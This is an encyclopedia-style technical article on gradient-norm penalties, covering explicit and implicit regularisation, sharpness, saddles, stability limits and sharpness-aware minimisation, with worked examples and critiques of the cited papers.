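# Gradient-norm penalties and the implicit regularisation of gradient descent in neural networks

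## Loss gradients and the different things called a gradient penalty

A gradient-norm penalty, also called gradient regularisation, is an extra term in a neural network's training objective, proportional to the squared length of the gradient of the training loss with respect to the network's parameters. Minimising the combined objective favours parameters where the loss is low and changes slowly as the parameters change. Interest in the method grew after *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (Barrett and Dherin, 2020) derived a term of the same form from ordinary training, which has no explicit penalty. The explicit penalty is still used. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) applied it to the reinforcement-learning stage of language-model training.

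A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters, which together form a vector θ. For each training example i, a per-example loss ℓᵢ(θ) measures how far the network's output is from the right answer. The training loss is the average over all N examples:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ)

Its gradient ∇L is the vector of partial derivatives, one for each parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and its length ‖∇L‖ is the slope in that direction. Gradient descent repeatedly steps the opposite way,

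θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ),

where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. An exact ∇L needs a pass through the whole training set, which makes it a full-batch gradient. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method in practice, makes do with the average gradient over a minibatch of B examples, takes a step, and moves on to the next minibatch. One complete pass through the data is an epoch.

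As the learning rate shrinks towards zero, the steps of gradient descent approach a continuous path called gradient flow, which obeys dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). Real training only approximates this path. For example, with the one-parameter loss L = ½θ² and a starting point of θ = 1, a single step with η = 0.5 lands on 0.5, whereas gradient flow run for the same time of 0.5 reaches e^(−0.5), about 0.61. The implicit penalty comes from discrepancies of this kind.

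The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and it describes how the gradient changes as the parameters change. Its eigenvalues measure curvature along perpendicular directions, and the largest of them is the sharpness. A flat minimum is one with low curvature. Large networks often have enough parameters to fit every training example exactly in many different ways. Each parameter setting that does so is an interpolating minimum, where every example's gradient is zero. Barrett and Dherin use a toy model in which these minima differ in sharpness. The model predicts y as abx, with two parameters a and b. For a single data point with x = y = 1, the loss is ½(ab − 1)², and every pair with ab = 1 is a perfect fit. The sharpness is 2 at a = b = 1 and about 100 at a = 10, b = 0.1.

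The ultimate goal is generalisation, the network's performance on data outside the training set. Ackermann and colleagues define it as the gap between test loss and training loss, but most experiments on gradient penalties report test accuracy, the share of unseen examples that the network classifies correctly. The main motive for penalising gradients is that many researchers suspect flat minima generalise better.

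Regularisation is anything that biases training towards solutions that generalise. Explicit regularisation adds a term to the objective. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Dynamics in Neural Networks with Exponential Spline Activations* (2026) gives the general form as the training loss plus a tunable coefficient times some function of the parameters. Implicit regularisation comes from the training procedure, with no such term in the objective. An experimenter can set an explicit coefficient to any value, but can change the implicit effect of finite steps only by changing the learning rate or the batch size, which has other effects as well.

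### The explicit penalty

The penalised loss is

L(θ) + μ‖∇L(θ)‖², where ‖∇L‖² = Σⱼ (∂L/∂θⱼ)².

This is Barrett and Dherin's definition, with their symbol μ for the strength. Setting μ = 0 gives back ordinary training. To minimise the sum by gradient descent one needs its gradient, and the chain rule applied to each squared derivative gives ∇‖∇L‖² = 2H∇L. The full update direction is therefore the negative of

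∇L + 2μH∇L.

The penalty contains only first derivatives, but its gradient involves the product H∇L, so the update depends on curvature. This product can be computed efficiently without forming the matrix H, which would be too large to build. The penalty is zero wherever ∇L is zero, including at any minimum of L, so it cannot turn a perfect fit into a worse one. It influences the path training takes, and therefore which minimum training reaches.

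### Penalties on the input gradient

Penalties on the parameter gradient are most often confused with penalties on the gradient with respect to the network's inputs. The input gradient measures how the loss changes when the input varies and the parameters stay fixed, so a small input gradient means that a slightly altered image, for example, gets nearly the same loss. In a linear model with prediction w·x, error r = w·x − y and loss ½r², the gradient with respect to the parameters w is rx, and the gradient with respect to the input x is rw. Their squared norms are r²‖x‖² and r²‖w‖² respectively. In this model, an input-gradient penalty therefore penalises large weights directly, while a parameter-gradient penalty penalises errors more heavily on large inputs.

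Input-gradient penalties are about thirty years older. *Improving generalization performance in character recognition* (Drucker and Le Cun, 1991) adds a term to the usual error so that small changes in a character's image barely change the output. The term is built from the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of outputs with respect to inputs. Most later work cites the journal paper, *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation* (Drucker and Le Cun, 1992). *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) connects the idea to an older technique by showing that adding random noise to the inputs during training is equivalent to adding a regularisation term to the error.

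*Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori, 2017) notes that the method had been rediscovered several times, including by Varga and colleagues themselves. They trained image classifiers on only 200 examples per class. Penalising the input gradient of the loss raised accuracy from 55.6% to 57.5% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, but lowered it from 49.6% to 48.7% on the hundred-class CIFAR-100. Runs varied by two or three points, so neither change is strong evidence of an effect. A variant that penalised a random combination of the input gradients of the network's raw class scores did better, reaching 59.2% on CIFAR-10 and 52.5% on CIFAR-100.

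Later work turned to adversarial robustness, meaning resistance to tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an input. In *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, Finlay and Oberman (2019) minimised the average of ℓ + (λ/2)‖∇ₓℓ‖², using a norm matched to the attack, and trained robust classifiers on the large ImageNet dataset in 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards. Such defences met scepticism because a network's loss can have a tiny input gradient at a data point and still rise sharply nearby. Attacks that follow the gradient then fail, and the network only looks robust. Finlay and Oberman therefore also attacked their networks with methods that use no gradients.

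Generative adversarial networks train a generator to produce data that a second network, the critic, cannot distinguish from real data. *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (2025) restates the usual form of their "gradient penalty" as λ times the average of (‖∇ₓf‖ − 1)², where f is the critic's output and x is its input. This penalty pushes the norm of an input gradient towards one, rather than pushing a loss gradient towards zero.

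Citations still conflate the two families. Dash, Abdi and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularized Natural Gradients*, cite Drucker and Le Cun's 1992 paper alongside Barrett and Dherin's as evidence that penalising the gradient norm leads training to flatter regions of the loss landscape. But Drucker and Le Cun penalised input gradients, as Barrett and Dherin note, so the 1992 results are evidence about a different penalty.

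### The unsquared norm, weight decay and clipping

Zhao, Zhang and Hu (2022), in *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning*, work with the right gradient but leave out the square: their objective is L + λ‖∇L‖. The gradient of that penalty is λH∇L/‖∇L‖, against 2μH∇L for the squared version. The directions agree and the strengths do not. At any given point the unsquared penalty acts like a squared one with

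μ = λ/(2‖∇L‖),

which grows as the gradient shrinks. With λ = 0.1, the equivalent μ is 0.05 where the gradient has length 1 and 5 where it has length 0.01. The squared penalty fades out as training settles into a minimum. The unsquared one keeps pushing, and it has no derivative at the minimum itself. No constant factor converts λ into μ, so results for one version carry over to the other only loosely.

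Weight decay adds a multiple of ‖θ‖², the squared length of the parameter vector. It pulls every parameter towards zero regardless of the data, and it generally shifts the minimum, since it still penalises the length of a parameter vector that fits the data perfectly. Weight decay coincides with a kind of input-gradient penalty in one case, a network with a single linear layer. There, the matrix of derivatives of the raw class scores with respect to the inputs is the weight matrix, so penalising its squared size is exactly weight decay, as Varga and colleagues observe. Experiments with the parameter-gradient penalty commonly use weight decay as well.

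Gradient clipping also uses ‖∇L‖ but adds no term to the objective. When the gradient is longer than a threshold c, clipping rescales it to length c and keeps its direction. *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization* (Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) clips the full-batch gradient at a length of 0.25 and describes the effect as that of a smaller learning rate wherever the gradient is large. The explicit penalty adds 2μH∇L to the gradient, which changes the step's direction unless ∇L is an eigenvector of H. The paper uses clipping and a gradient penalty together, so its experiments have to separate the two effects.

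### Full-batch, minibatch and per-example gradients

Even with the right variable and the right power, "the squared gradient norm" can mean three quantities. They differ in how much averaging comes before the squaring:

- full-batch: ‖∇L‖², the squared norm of the average gradient over all N examples;
- minibatch: (1/m) Σₖ ‖∇Lₖ‖², where Lₖ is the average loss on minibatch k and m is the number of minibatches;
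- per-example: (1/N) Σᵢ ‖∇ℓᵢ‖².

The full-batch and per-example quantities can differ even with only two examples. Suppose the examples' gradients at some θ are +1 and −1. The average gradient is 0, so the full-batch quantity is 0. Both squared gradients are 1, so their average, the per-example quantity, is 1. This θ is a stationary point of the training loss only because the two gradients cancel.

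The difference can move the solution. Let ℓ₁ = (3/2)(θ + 1/3)² and ℓ₂ = ½(θ − 1)², whose gradients at θ = 0 are +1 and −1. The training loss is θ² plus a constant, with its minimum at 0. The full-batch penalty is 4μθ², which leaves the minimum alone. The per-example penalty is μ(5θ² + 2θ + 1), which has a slope at 0, and with μ = 0.1 the minimum of the penalised loss moves to about −0.07. The move is towards the minimum of the more sharply curved example. (If the two curvatures were equal, the two penalties would differ by a constant and nothing would move.)

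Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, give the general relation. Let Γ be the variance of the per-example gradients, (1/N) Σᵢ ‖∇ℓᵢ − ∇L‖². If one divides the data at random into minibatches of size B, the expected minibatch quantity is

‖∇L‖² + [(N − B)/(N − 1)] · Γ/B.

Setting B = N removes the second term and leaves the full-batch norm. Setting B = 1 gives the per-example quantity, ‖∇L‖² + Γ. For four examples with gradients +1, +1, −1 and −1 and minibatches of two, the formula gives 1/3, because two of the six possible pairs have matching signs and a squared average of 1, while the other four average to zero. When the dataset is much larger than the minibatch, the extra term is close to Γ/B, so doubling the batch size roughly halves it. At an interpolating minimum, every example's gradient is zero, so all three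 quantities are zero.

The minibatch and per-example penalties therefore partly penalise disagreement between examples. Meng, Cao and Zou (2023), in *Per-Example Gradient Regularization Improves Learning Signals from Noisy Data*, interpret the per-example penalty as a control on variance. The size of the group whose gradient is penalised matters a good deal in practice. Novack, Kaur and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the Mechanisms Behind Implicit Regularization in SGD*, trained an 18-layer image network on CIFAR-100 with large batches of 5,120, split each batch into smaller groups and penalised the groups' gradients. Test accuracy was 66.5% without a penalty, 70.2% with groups of 128 and 64.2% with groups of 2,560, even though they tuned the learning rate and the penalty coefficient separately for each group size. They also tested a related penalty, the trace of the Fisher information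 matrix, which replaces the true labels with labels drawn at random from the network's own predictions.

A paper's formula does not always show which quantity the code penalised. Zhao and colleagues define their penalty on the loss over the whole training set, but their algorithm computes it on one minibatch at a time. Most SGD implementations do the same, because the purpose of minibatches is to avoid computing a full-batch gradient at every step.

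### Coefficients in the literature

Papers also scale the penalty differently. *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning* (Karakida, Takase and colleagues, 2022) puts a factor of ½ in front, which cancels the 2 in the penalty's gradient, 2H∇L. Smith and colleagues use ¼ because that factor appears in their analysis of finite steps. Geiping and colleagues tie the strength μ to their step size τ, so μ rises and falls with the learning-rate schedule.

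| Work | Penalty as written | Gradient in the formula | μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and Dherin | μ‖∇L‖² | full-batch | μ |
| Smith and colleagues | (λ/4)‖∇Lₖ‖², averaged over k | minibatch | λ/4 |
| Karakida and colleagues | (γ/2)‖∇L‖² | full-batch | γ/2 |
| Geiping and colleagues | (ατ/4)‖∇Lₖ‖², averaged over k | minibatch | ατ/4 |
| Novack and colleagues | λ‖∇Lₖ‖², averaged over k | groups within a large batch | λ |
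| Meng and colleagues | (λ/2)‖∇ℓᵢ‖², averaged over i | per-example | λ/2 |

The conversion matters when comparing results. The best coefficient Smith and colleagues found in their main experiment, λ = 2⁻⁶ (about 0.016), corresponds to μ ≈ 0.004. Geiping and colleagues set α = 1, which gives μ = 0.1 at a learning rate of 0.4. It is natural to compare μ with a learning rate because multiplying either by the Hessian gives a dimensionless quantity.

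Ackermann and colleagues are harder to place because their objective and update rule imply different values of μ. The objective gives the squared norm a weight of γ, which would make μ = γ. But the update rule multiplies a finite-difference approximation of H∇L by γ/2, and H∇L is half the gradient of ‖∇L‖², so the update as printed corresponds to μ = γ/4.

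## What the explicit penalty does to the loss surface

The penalised gradient factors into a matrix and a vector:

∇L + 2μH∇L = (I + 2μH)∇L,

where I is the identity matrix. The matrix acts separately on each eigenvector of the Hessian. If ∇L has a component g along an eigenvector with curvature λ, the penalised gradient has the component (1 + 2μλ)g. With μ = 0.05, the penalty doubles the component in a direction of curvature 10 and adds only 1% in a direction of curvature 0.1. Negative curvature, where the slope steepens on the way down, has the opposite effect. There the factor is below one, reaches zero at λ = −1/(2μ), and is negative beyond that, so a step down the penalised loss goes up the training loss in that direction.

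Differentiating once more gives the Hessian of the penalised loss, H + 2μH² plus a term that multiplies third derivatives of L by ∇L. At a critical point, where ∇L = 0, the last term vanishes. What remains, H + 2μH², has the same eigenvectors as H, and each curvature λ becomes λ(1 + 2μλ). For μ = 0.05:

| Curvature of L | Factor 1 + 2μλ | Curvature of the penalised loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 1,100 |
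| 10 | 2 | 20 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| −5 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| −10 | 0 | 0 |
| −20 | −1 | 20 |

Minima stay minima. Barrett and Dherin prove this for the penalty implied by finite steps, and the proof works for any positive μ. The penalty is zero at the minimum and never negative nearby, so it can only raise the surroundings. A sharp minimum and a flat one with equal training loss therefore still tie after the penalty, and any preference for the flat one has to come from somewhere other than the values at the bottom. (This holds for the full-batch penalty, not for the per-example one.)

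The penalty also increases the ratio between the largest and smallest curvatures at a minimum. If these are 10 and 0.1, a penalty with μ = 0.05 raises their ratio from 100 to 198. Gradient descent slows down when this ratio is large, because the sharpest direction limits the step size and the flattest one then needs many steps. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018) describes multiplication by the Hessian as the inverse of Newton's method, which divides by the curvature to even out such differences.

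### Saddles and new stationary points

A saddle is a critical point with at least one downhill direction. If the curvature in that direction is −a, the penalised curvature is a(2μa − 1), which is positive once a exceeds 1/(2μ). When every downhill direction at a saddle passes this threshold, the saddle becomes a local minimum of the penalised loss. A maximum can also become a local minimum. Balduzzi and colleagues give the example L = −(κ/2)(x² + y²), which has its maximum at the origin. Descent with the gradient-norm term added climbs to this maximum when κ exceeds 1/(2μ), in the notation used here.

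Balduzzi and colleagues were addressing consensus optimisation, a method that *The Numerics of GANs* (2017) proposed for training generative adversarial networks. It adds the gradient of a squared gradient norm to the update of two competing networks. The same paper had warned against minimising the squared norm alone, because the search can end at unstable stationary points, and reported that this did not work well in practice. Balduzzi and colleagues suggested reversing the sign of the extra term wherever the curvature along the gradient is negative, so that the term does not pull descent towards a maximum.

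Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) updates the parameters with the gradient taken after a small uphill step. In the unnormalised version the uphill step is ρ∇L, so the update follows −∇L(θ + ρ∇L). On a quadratic loss, ∇L(θ + ρ∇L) is exactly (I + ρH)∇L, the penalised gradient with μ = ρ/2. Monzio Compagnoni, Biggio and colleagues (2023), in *An SDE for Modeling SAM*, showed that a larger ρ strengthens the pull towards critical points of every kind, and derived conditions under which unnormalised SAM converges to a saddle or a maximum.

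The penalty can also create stationary points where the training loss has none. The penalised gradient is zero whenever

H∇L = −∇L/(2μ),

that is, wherever ∇L is an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue −1/(2μ). At such a point the training loss still has a slope, and the penalty exactly cancels it. As μ grows without limit, the condition becomes H∇L = 0. Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020), in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, call points of this limiting kind gradient-flat, and illustrate them with the function

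L(x, y) = x⁴/4 − 3x² + 9x + 0.9y⁴ + 5y² + 40.

The only critical point of L is a minimum at (−3, 0), where L = 6.25. Along the line y = 0, the slope in x is positive everywhere to the right of that minimum, so plain gradient flow from (3, 0) converges to it. The curvature in x is 3x² − 6, which is at least −6, so the penalty adds no stationary points for μ under 1/12. With μ = 0.5, the critical curvature is −1, which occurs at x ≈ ±1.29. The point (1.29, 0) is then a local minimum of the penalised loss, and penalised flow from (3, 0) stops there, with a training loss of 47.3 and a slope of 3.4.

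Frye and colleagues found the same kind of obstacle in neural networks. They searched for critical points of a small nonlinear network's loss using Newton-MR, which measures progress by the squared gradient norm. The search almost always encountered gradient-flat points and sometimes converged to them. However, those runs correspond to a penalty without a training loss, and people train with coefficients far from that limit. As long as every curvature stays above −1/(2μ), the matrix I + 2μH has only positive eigenvalues, so the penalised loss has exactly the stationary points of L, and no saddle becomes a minimum. For the best coefficient in the main experiment of Smith and colleagues, μ ≈ 0.004, this threshold is about −128. For the μ = 0.1 of Geiping and colleagues, it is −5, which is easier to reach.

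Negative curvature also fades as a network fits its data. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian Component Explains Mysteries in Sharpness Regularization*, split the Hessian into two parts. The Gauss–Newton part comes from treating the network's output as linear in the parameters, and it has no negative eigenvalues for squared error and cross-entropy. The second part multiplies the output's second derivatives by the slope of the loss with respect to the output. All negative curvature comes from this second part, which is zero at an interpolating minimum. Saddles are therefore more likely to cause trouble at high loss, such as early in training, than near a good fit.

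*Saddle Point Evasion via Curvature-Regularized Gradient Dynamics* (2026) penalises the negative eigenvalues of the Hessian instead of the gradient norm. Saddles of the original function are then no longer critical points of the penalised function, so descent passes through them.

### The stability limit

Close to a minimum, a step of gradient descent multiplies the displacement along each eigenvector by 1 − ηλ. The displacement shrinks only if ηλ < 2, so descent can settle at a minimum only if its sharpness is below 2/η. The penalty replaces λ by λ(1 + 2μλ), and the condition becomes

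ηλ(1 + 2μλ) < 2, or λ < [√(1 + 16μ/η) − 1]/(4μ).

With η = 0.1 the limit is 20 without a penalty and 10 with μ = 0.05, because 0.1 × 10 × (1 + 1) = 2. Raising μ to 0.5 lowers it to 4. For large μ the limit is close to 1/√(μη), so each further halving takes a fourfold increase in μ. (Doubling the learning rate to 0.2 would also have brought the limit down from 20 to 10, with no penalty at all.)

The limit matters because networks often train close to it. In full-batch training, the sharpness commonly rises until it hovers near 2/η while the loss falls unevenly, a regime known as the edge of stability. In this regime, a lower limit means a flatter region. Agarwala and Dauphin (2023), in *SAM operates far from home*, tested this with unnormalised SAM, whose stability condition is the one above with ρ = 2μ. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with squared error and minibatches. Under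 plain SGD, ηλ stayed near 2 while the learning rate was high. With SAM, ηλ fell below 2, and η(λ + ρλ²) instead stayed close to 2, often slightly above it. When they switched SAM on or off after 2,500 steps, the sharpness quickly moved to the other limit. This is good evidence for the mechanism, although SAM and the gradient-norm penalty coincide exactly only on a quadratic loss.

The unsquared penalty has no fixed limit. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and the Edge of Stability* (2023) derives the condition for ordinary SAM, whose uphill step has a constant length ρ:

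λ < (‖∇L‖/2ρ) · [√(1 + 8ρ/(η‖∇L‖)) − 1].

This is the limit for the squared penalty with μ = ρ/(2‖∇L‖), the same conversion as for the unsquared norm. With η = ρ = 0.1, the limit is 10 where the gradient norm is 1 and about 1.4 where it is 0.01. The limit keeps falling as training converges.

### Squared error and the neural tangent kernel

For squared error, the penalty has a form that shows what it measures. Let the network produce one number f(xᵢ) for each example, with residual rᵢ = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ, and let L = (1/2N) Σᵢ rᵢ². Then ∇L = (1/N) Σᵢ rᵢ∇f(xᵢ), and squaring its length gives

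‖∇L‖² = (1/N²) Σᵢⱼ rᵢrⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ), where K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ∇f(xᵢ)·∇f(xⱼ).

The table K of these inner products is the neural tangent kernel. A small gradient step on example j alone changes the prediction for example i in proportion to K(xᵢ, xⱼ). In very wide networks K barely changes during training, but in general it depends on the parameters, so the penalty can affect it.

Dividing the penalty by the loss cancels the overall size of the residuals. The ratio ‖∇L‖²/L is twice a weighted average of the eigenvalues of K/N, where the weights are the squared components of the residual vector along the eigenvectors. At a perfect fit, the nonzero eigenvalues of K/N are also those of the Hessian, so near a perfect fit the ratio measures curvature in the directions where error remains.

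Agarwala and Dauphin tracked the largest kernel eigenvalue while training a fully connected network on two of the CIFAR classes with full-batch steps. Their loss is a sum over examples, so the eigenvalue needs no division by N. With η = 0.004, plain gradient descent brought the eigenvalue to the usual limit of 500. SAM with ρ = 0.01, which corresponds to μ = 0.005, held it near the lower limit of about 179 that the stability condition predicts.

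Barrett and Dherin also argue from the kernel form that the penalty pushes the entries for different examples towards zero, making their gradients orthogonal, so that corrections for one example stop interfering with those for another. The formula doesn't support this for a full-batch penalty. If two examples both have residual 1, the sum is K₁₁ + K₂₂ + 2K₁₂, which is smallest when K₁₂ is as negative as possible. The two gradients then interfere in the worst way, by pointing in opposite directions and cancelling.

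### From a small gradient to a flat minimum

Two common arguments connect the penalty with flat minima more directly. The first, from Barrett and Dherin, is geometric. They treat the loss as a surface above parameter space and define its slope at a point as the tangent of the angle between the surface and the horizontal. This slope equals ‖∇L‖, so the penalised loss is L + μ·slope². They conclude that the explicit penalty drives a model toward "flat minima (with zero slope)".

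Zhao and colleagues use Lipschitz continuity to argue that reducing the gradient norm leads to flat minima. A function has Lipschitz constant C on a region if its values at any two points of the region differ by at most C times the distance between them. A loss with a small constant around a minimum can't change much nearby, so the minimum is flat in this sense. By the mean value theorem, the difference between L(θ′) and L(θ) is at most ‖∇L(ζ)‖ times the distance from θ to θ′, for some point ζ between them. As θ′ approaches θ, the constant approaches ‖∇L(θ)‖. Ackermann and colleagues repeated this argument in 2026 to justify the penalty for language models.

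Both arguments fail at the minimum itself. Every smooth minimum has zero slope, whether its sharpness is 2 or 100, so the limiting Lipschitz constant is also zero. The gradients differ only away from the minimum. For a quadratic loss, the steepest gradient within a distance of 0.1 from the minimum is 0.2 if the sharpness is 2 and 10 if it is 100. Letting θ′ approach θ discards this information. Besides the geometric argument, Barrett and Dherin present the preference for flat minima as a prediction, in which small local effects add up along the path of training, and they test it by experiment. They also name a surface on which the prediction fails, a "Mexican hat" whose minima form a ring and are all equally flat.

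The argument is sounder when it compares points of equal loss. In a one-dimensional valley L = ½λθ², the squared gradient is λ²θ², which equals 2λL. At a loss of 0.01, the squared gradient is 0.04 if the curvature λ is 2, and 2.0 if λ is 100. With μ = 0.05, the penalty raises the loss to 0.012 in the first valley and 0.11 in the second. It raises the walls of a sharp valley without moving its floor, so it can redirect training only while the loss is above zero, and only if more than one route is available. Gradient flow that has already entered an isolated valley will still reach the bottom, however sharp the valley is. In an overparameterised network, the perfect fits often form connected curves or surfaces, so the route determines which perfect fit training reaches.

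### Rescaling the weights

The penalty can also fall without any change in what the network computes. Many networks follow a layer with normalisation, which rescales the layer's outputs to a standard mean and variance. Multiplying all the weights of such a layer by a positive number c then leaves the function unchanged. Writing θ for these weights alone, L(cθ) = L(θ). Differentiating both sides gives

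∇L(cθ) = ∇L(θ)/c and H(cθ) = H(θ)/c².

Doubling the weights halves the gradient and divides the penalty and every curvature by four, but doesn't change the network's predictions.

Descent on the penalised loss takes this way out. Since L doesn't change along the line through θ and the origin, ∇L is perpendicular to θ, and plain gradient flow keeps ‖θ‖ constant. The penalty does change along that line, and under the penalised flow

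d‖θ‖²/dt = 4μ‖∇L‖².

The weights grow as long as the gradient is nonzero, so part of any measured drop in gradient norm or sharpness may be due to their larger scale. Weight decay opposes this growth, so it interacts with the gradient penalty in networks with normalisation. The problem extends beyond gradient penalties because sharpness depends on scale in the same way. Zhao and colleagues mention an adaptive variant of SAM that others designed to be invariant to one such rescaling, but their own penalty lacks this invariance.

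### The two-parameter model

The toy model abx from the previous section, the simplest of the diagonal linear networks that theorists study, shows how a penalty that vanishes at every minimum can still influence which one training reaches. For a general data point, its loss is E = (y − abx)²/2 and its squared gradient is 2x²(a² + b²)E, so the penalised loss is

E · [1 + 2μx²(a² + b²)].

The sharpness at a perfect fit is x²(a² + b²), which is smallest where a and b are equal in size. Barrett and Dherin average the squared derivatives over the two parameters, so their formula lacks the factor of 2 and their coefficient of 0.5 corresponds to μ = 0.25.

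Under plain gradient flow, a changes at the rate bx(y − abx) and b at the rate ax(y − abx). The rate of change of a² is then 2abx(y − abx), and that of b² is exactly the same. The difference a² − b² never changes, so the starting point fixes the endpoint. The penalty adds a pull towards the origin, −4μx²E·a for a and −4μx²E·b for b, and the difference now obeys

d(a² − b²)/dt = −8μx²E · (a² − b²).

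The penalty narrows the gap between the parameters until the loss reaches zero, so training ends at a flatter minimum than it would have reached without the penalty.

Barrett and Dherin use x = 1 and y = 0.6, for which the flattest perfect fit is a = b ≈ 0.77, with sharpness 1.2. Solving the flow equations from their two starting points gives the following sharpness at the end of training:

| Start (a, b) | μ | Plain flow | Penalised flow | Flattest possible |
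|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.8, 3.5) | 0.25 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| (75, 74.925) | 0.0205 | 11.3 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

From the nearer start, b² − a² falls from 4.41 to about 2.87, so the endpoint is well short of the flattest minimum, although Barrett and Dherin describe the penalised flow as reaching the flattest region. A stronger penalty would help little, because a larger μ evens out the parameters faster but also makes the loss fall faster, which leaves less time for this. However large μ is, the flow from (2.8, 3.5) ends with a sharpness of at least about 2.9. The distant start does better despite a much smaller μ, because the loss begins far higher and the penalty evens out the parameters much more as it falls.

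Too strong a penalty brings back the problem with saddles. At a = b = 0 the model has a saddle with curvatures 0.6 and −0.6 and a training loss of 0.18. Once μ exceeds 1/(2 × 0.6), about 0.83, the saddle becomes a local minimum of the penalised loss. Training that starts from very small weights then shrinks them to zero and never fits the data point.

Flatness also has no effect on generalisation in this model, because every perfect fit has ab = 0.6 and therefore predicts 0.6x. Barrett and Dherin report lower test error at the test point x = 0.5, y = 0.6 with a stronger penalty. But every perfect fit has a test error of 0.045 there, so any difference must come from runs that had not fully converged. Experiments on real networks are needed to determine whether flatness predicts their test accuracy.

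With more than one data point, the preference for flat minima can be much weaker. Agarwala and Dauphin studied models whose outputs are quadratic functions of the parameters, a family that includes abx. They calculated that, on average over random models, the first step of unnormalised SAM lowers each eigenvalue of the kernel in proportion to the squared component of the residual in that eigenvalue's direction. Training removes error fastest in the sharpest directions, so the effect on the largest eigenvalues fades early. In abx there is a single residual, which lasts until training ends. In their simulations with a small learning rate, η = 0.003, SAM with ρ = 0.04 (equivalent to μ = 0.02) did not reduce the largest eigenvalue, which in some runs ended higher than without SAM. At a learning rate of 0.08, SAM strongly reduced the largest eigenvalue, which settled at the stability limit.

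## The penalty implied by finite steps of gradient descent and SGD

Each step of gradient descent follows a straight line, while gradient flow follows a curve. Over many steps, this discrepancy favours lower gradient norms, much as a weak explicit penalty would. The size of the effect can be calculated using backward error analysis, a method from the numerical solution of differential equations. A solver that moves in finite steps strays from the exact solution, and the method involves finding a slightly different equation whose exact solution stays closer to the solver's points. Here the original equation is gradient flow, and the solver is gradient descent, which is Euler's method, the simplest solver. Barrett and Dherin, who brought backward error analysis to implicit regularisation, trace it to James Wilkinson's work on numerical linear algebra around 1960.

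### One step of gradient descent

Let g and H be the gradient and Hessian of L at the current parameters θ. Gradient flow leaves θ with velocity −g. As it moves, the gradient changes at the rate −Hg, so the velocity changes at the rate Hg. After a time η the flow has reached

θ − ηg + (η²/2)Hg + O(η³),

where O(η³) stands for terms that shrink at least as fast as η³. One step of gradient descent lands on θ − ηg. The gap between them is (η²/2)Hg, to leading order.

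*Learning the identity* (2026) closes the gap in a few lines. Add an unknown term ηR to the loss and follow gradient flow on L + ηR for the same time. The new term changes the velocity by −η∇R, and the flow now reaches

θ − ηg − η²∇R + (η²/2)Hg + O(η³).

This agrees with the gradient descent step up to order η² if ∇R = ½Hg. Since the gradient of ‖∇L‖² is 2Hg, the right choice is R = ¼‖∇L‖², and the modified loss is

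L + (η/4)‖∇L‖².

Barrett and Dherin derived this implicit penalty, which equals the explicit penalty with μ = η/4. The one-step error falls from order η² to order η³. A run of fixed duration takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η, so the error accumulated over the run falls from order η to order η².

The one-parameter loss L = ½θ² from the first section makes a quick test. Its modified loss is ½θ²(1 + η/2), and both flows have exact solutions. Starting from θ = 1:

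| η | Gradient descent step | Flow of L | Flow of the modified loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6065 | 0.5353 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.90484 | 0.90032 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95123 | 0.95004 |

Halving η from 0.1 to 0.05 divides the error of the original flow by 3.9 and that of the modified flow by 7.9, close to the predicted factors of 4 and 8.

The penalty is only the first term of a series. In a direction of curvature λ, the flow that matches gradient descent exactly has curvature

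−ln(1 − ηλ)/η = λ + ηλ²/2 + η²λ³/3 + …

and the gradient-norm penalty supplies the term ηλ²/2. That is 93% of the total correction at ηλ = 0.1 and 65% at ηλ = 0.5. Once ηλ exceeds 1, each step overshoots the minimum and no gradient flow can imitate it. For general losses the full series usually diverges, so one has to cut it off somewhere. Barrett and Dherin cite a theorem that guarantees a good approximation below some learning rate, but they could not calculate that rate for a network. They argue from their experiments that the valid range overlaps substantially with the learning rates people use.

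The modified loss is also not unique. Rosca and Deisenroth (2023), in *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent*, point out that matching one step determines the correction only at the point where the step begins. If the correction may depend on that starting point, many other flows match the step equally well. The gradient-norm penalty comes from requiring a single flow to match every step. The penalty describes where the steps go, but the algorithm never computes it.

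### The check on the model abx

For the two-parameter model abx, with loss E = ½(y − abx)², one can calculate the effect of a discrete step exactly. Let r = y − abx. A step changes a to a + ηbxr and b to b + ηaxr. Squaring both and subtracting, the terms 2ηabxr cancel, and the step multiplies a² − b² by

1 − η²x²r² = 1 − 2η²x²E.

An explicit penalty shrinks a² − b² at the relative rate 8μx²E, by the flow equation in the previous section. Setting μ = η/4 makes that rate 2ηx²E, so over a time η the penalty removes a fraction 2η²x²E, to leading order. The discrete step removes the same fraction.

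In *Gradient Descent Converges Linearly to Flatter Minima than Gradient Flow*, Beneventano and Woodworth (2025) show that this identity holds separately for each unit in a hidden layer of any width. Gradient descent with a moderate step size therefore ends at a flatter minimum than gradient flow, though almost never at the flattest one. They also find a trade-off between flatness and speed. The total shrinkage depends on the sum of the squared residuals over all steps, so a run that converges slowly shrinks the imbalance more, and a smaller imbalance slows convergence.

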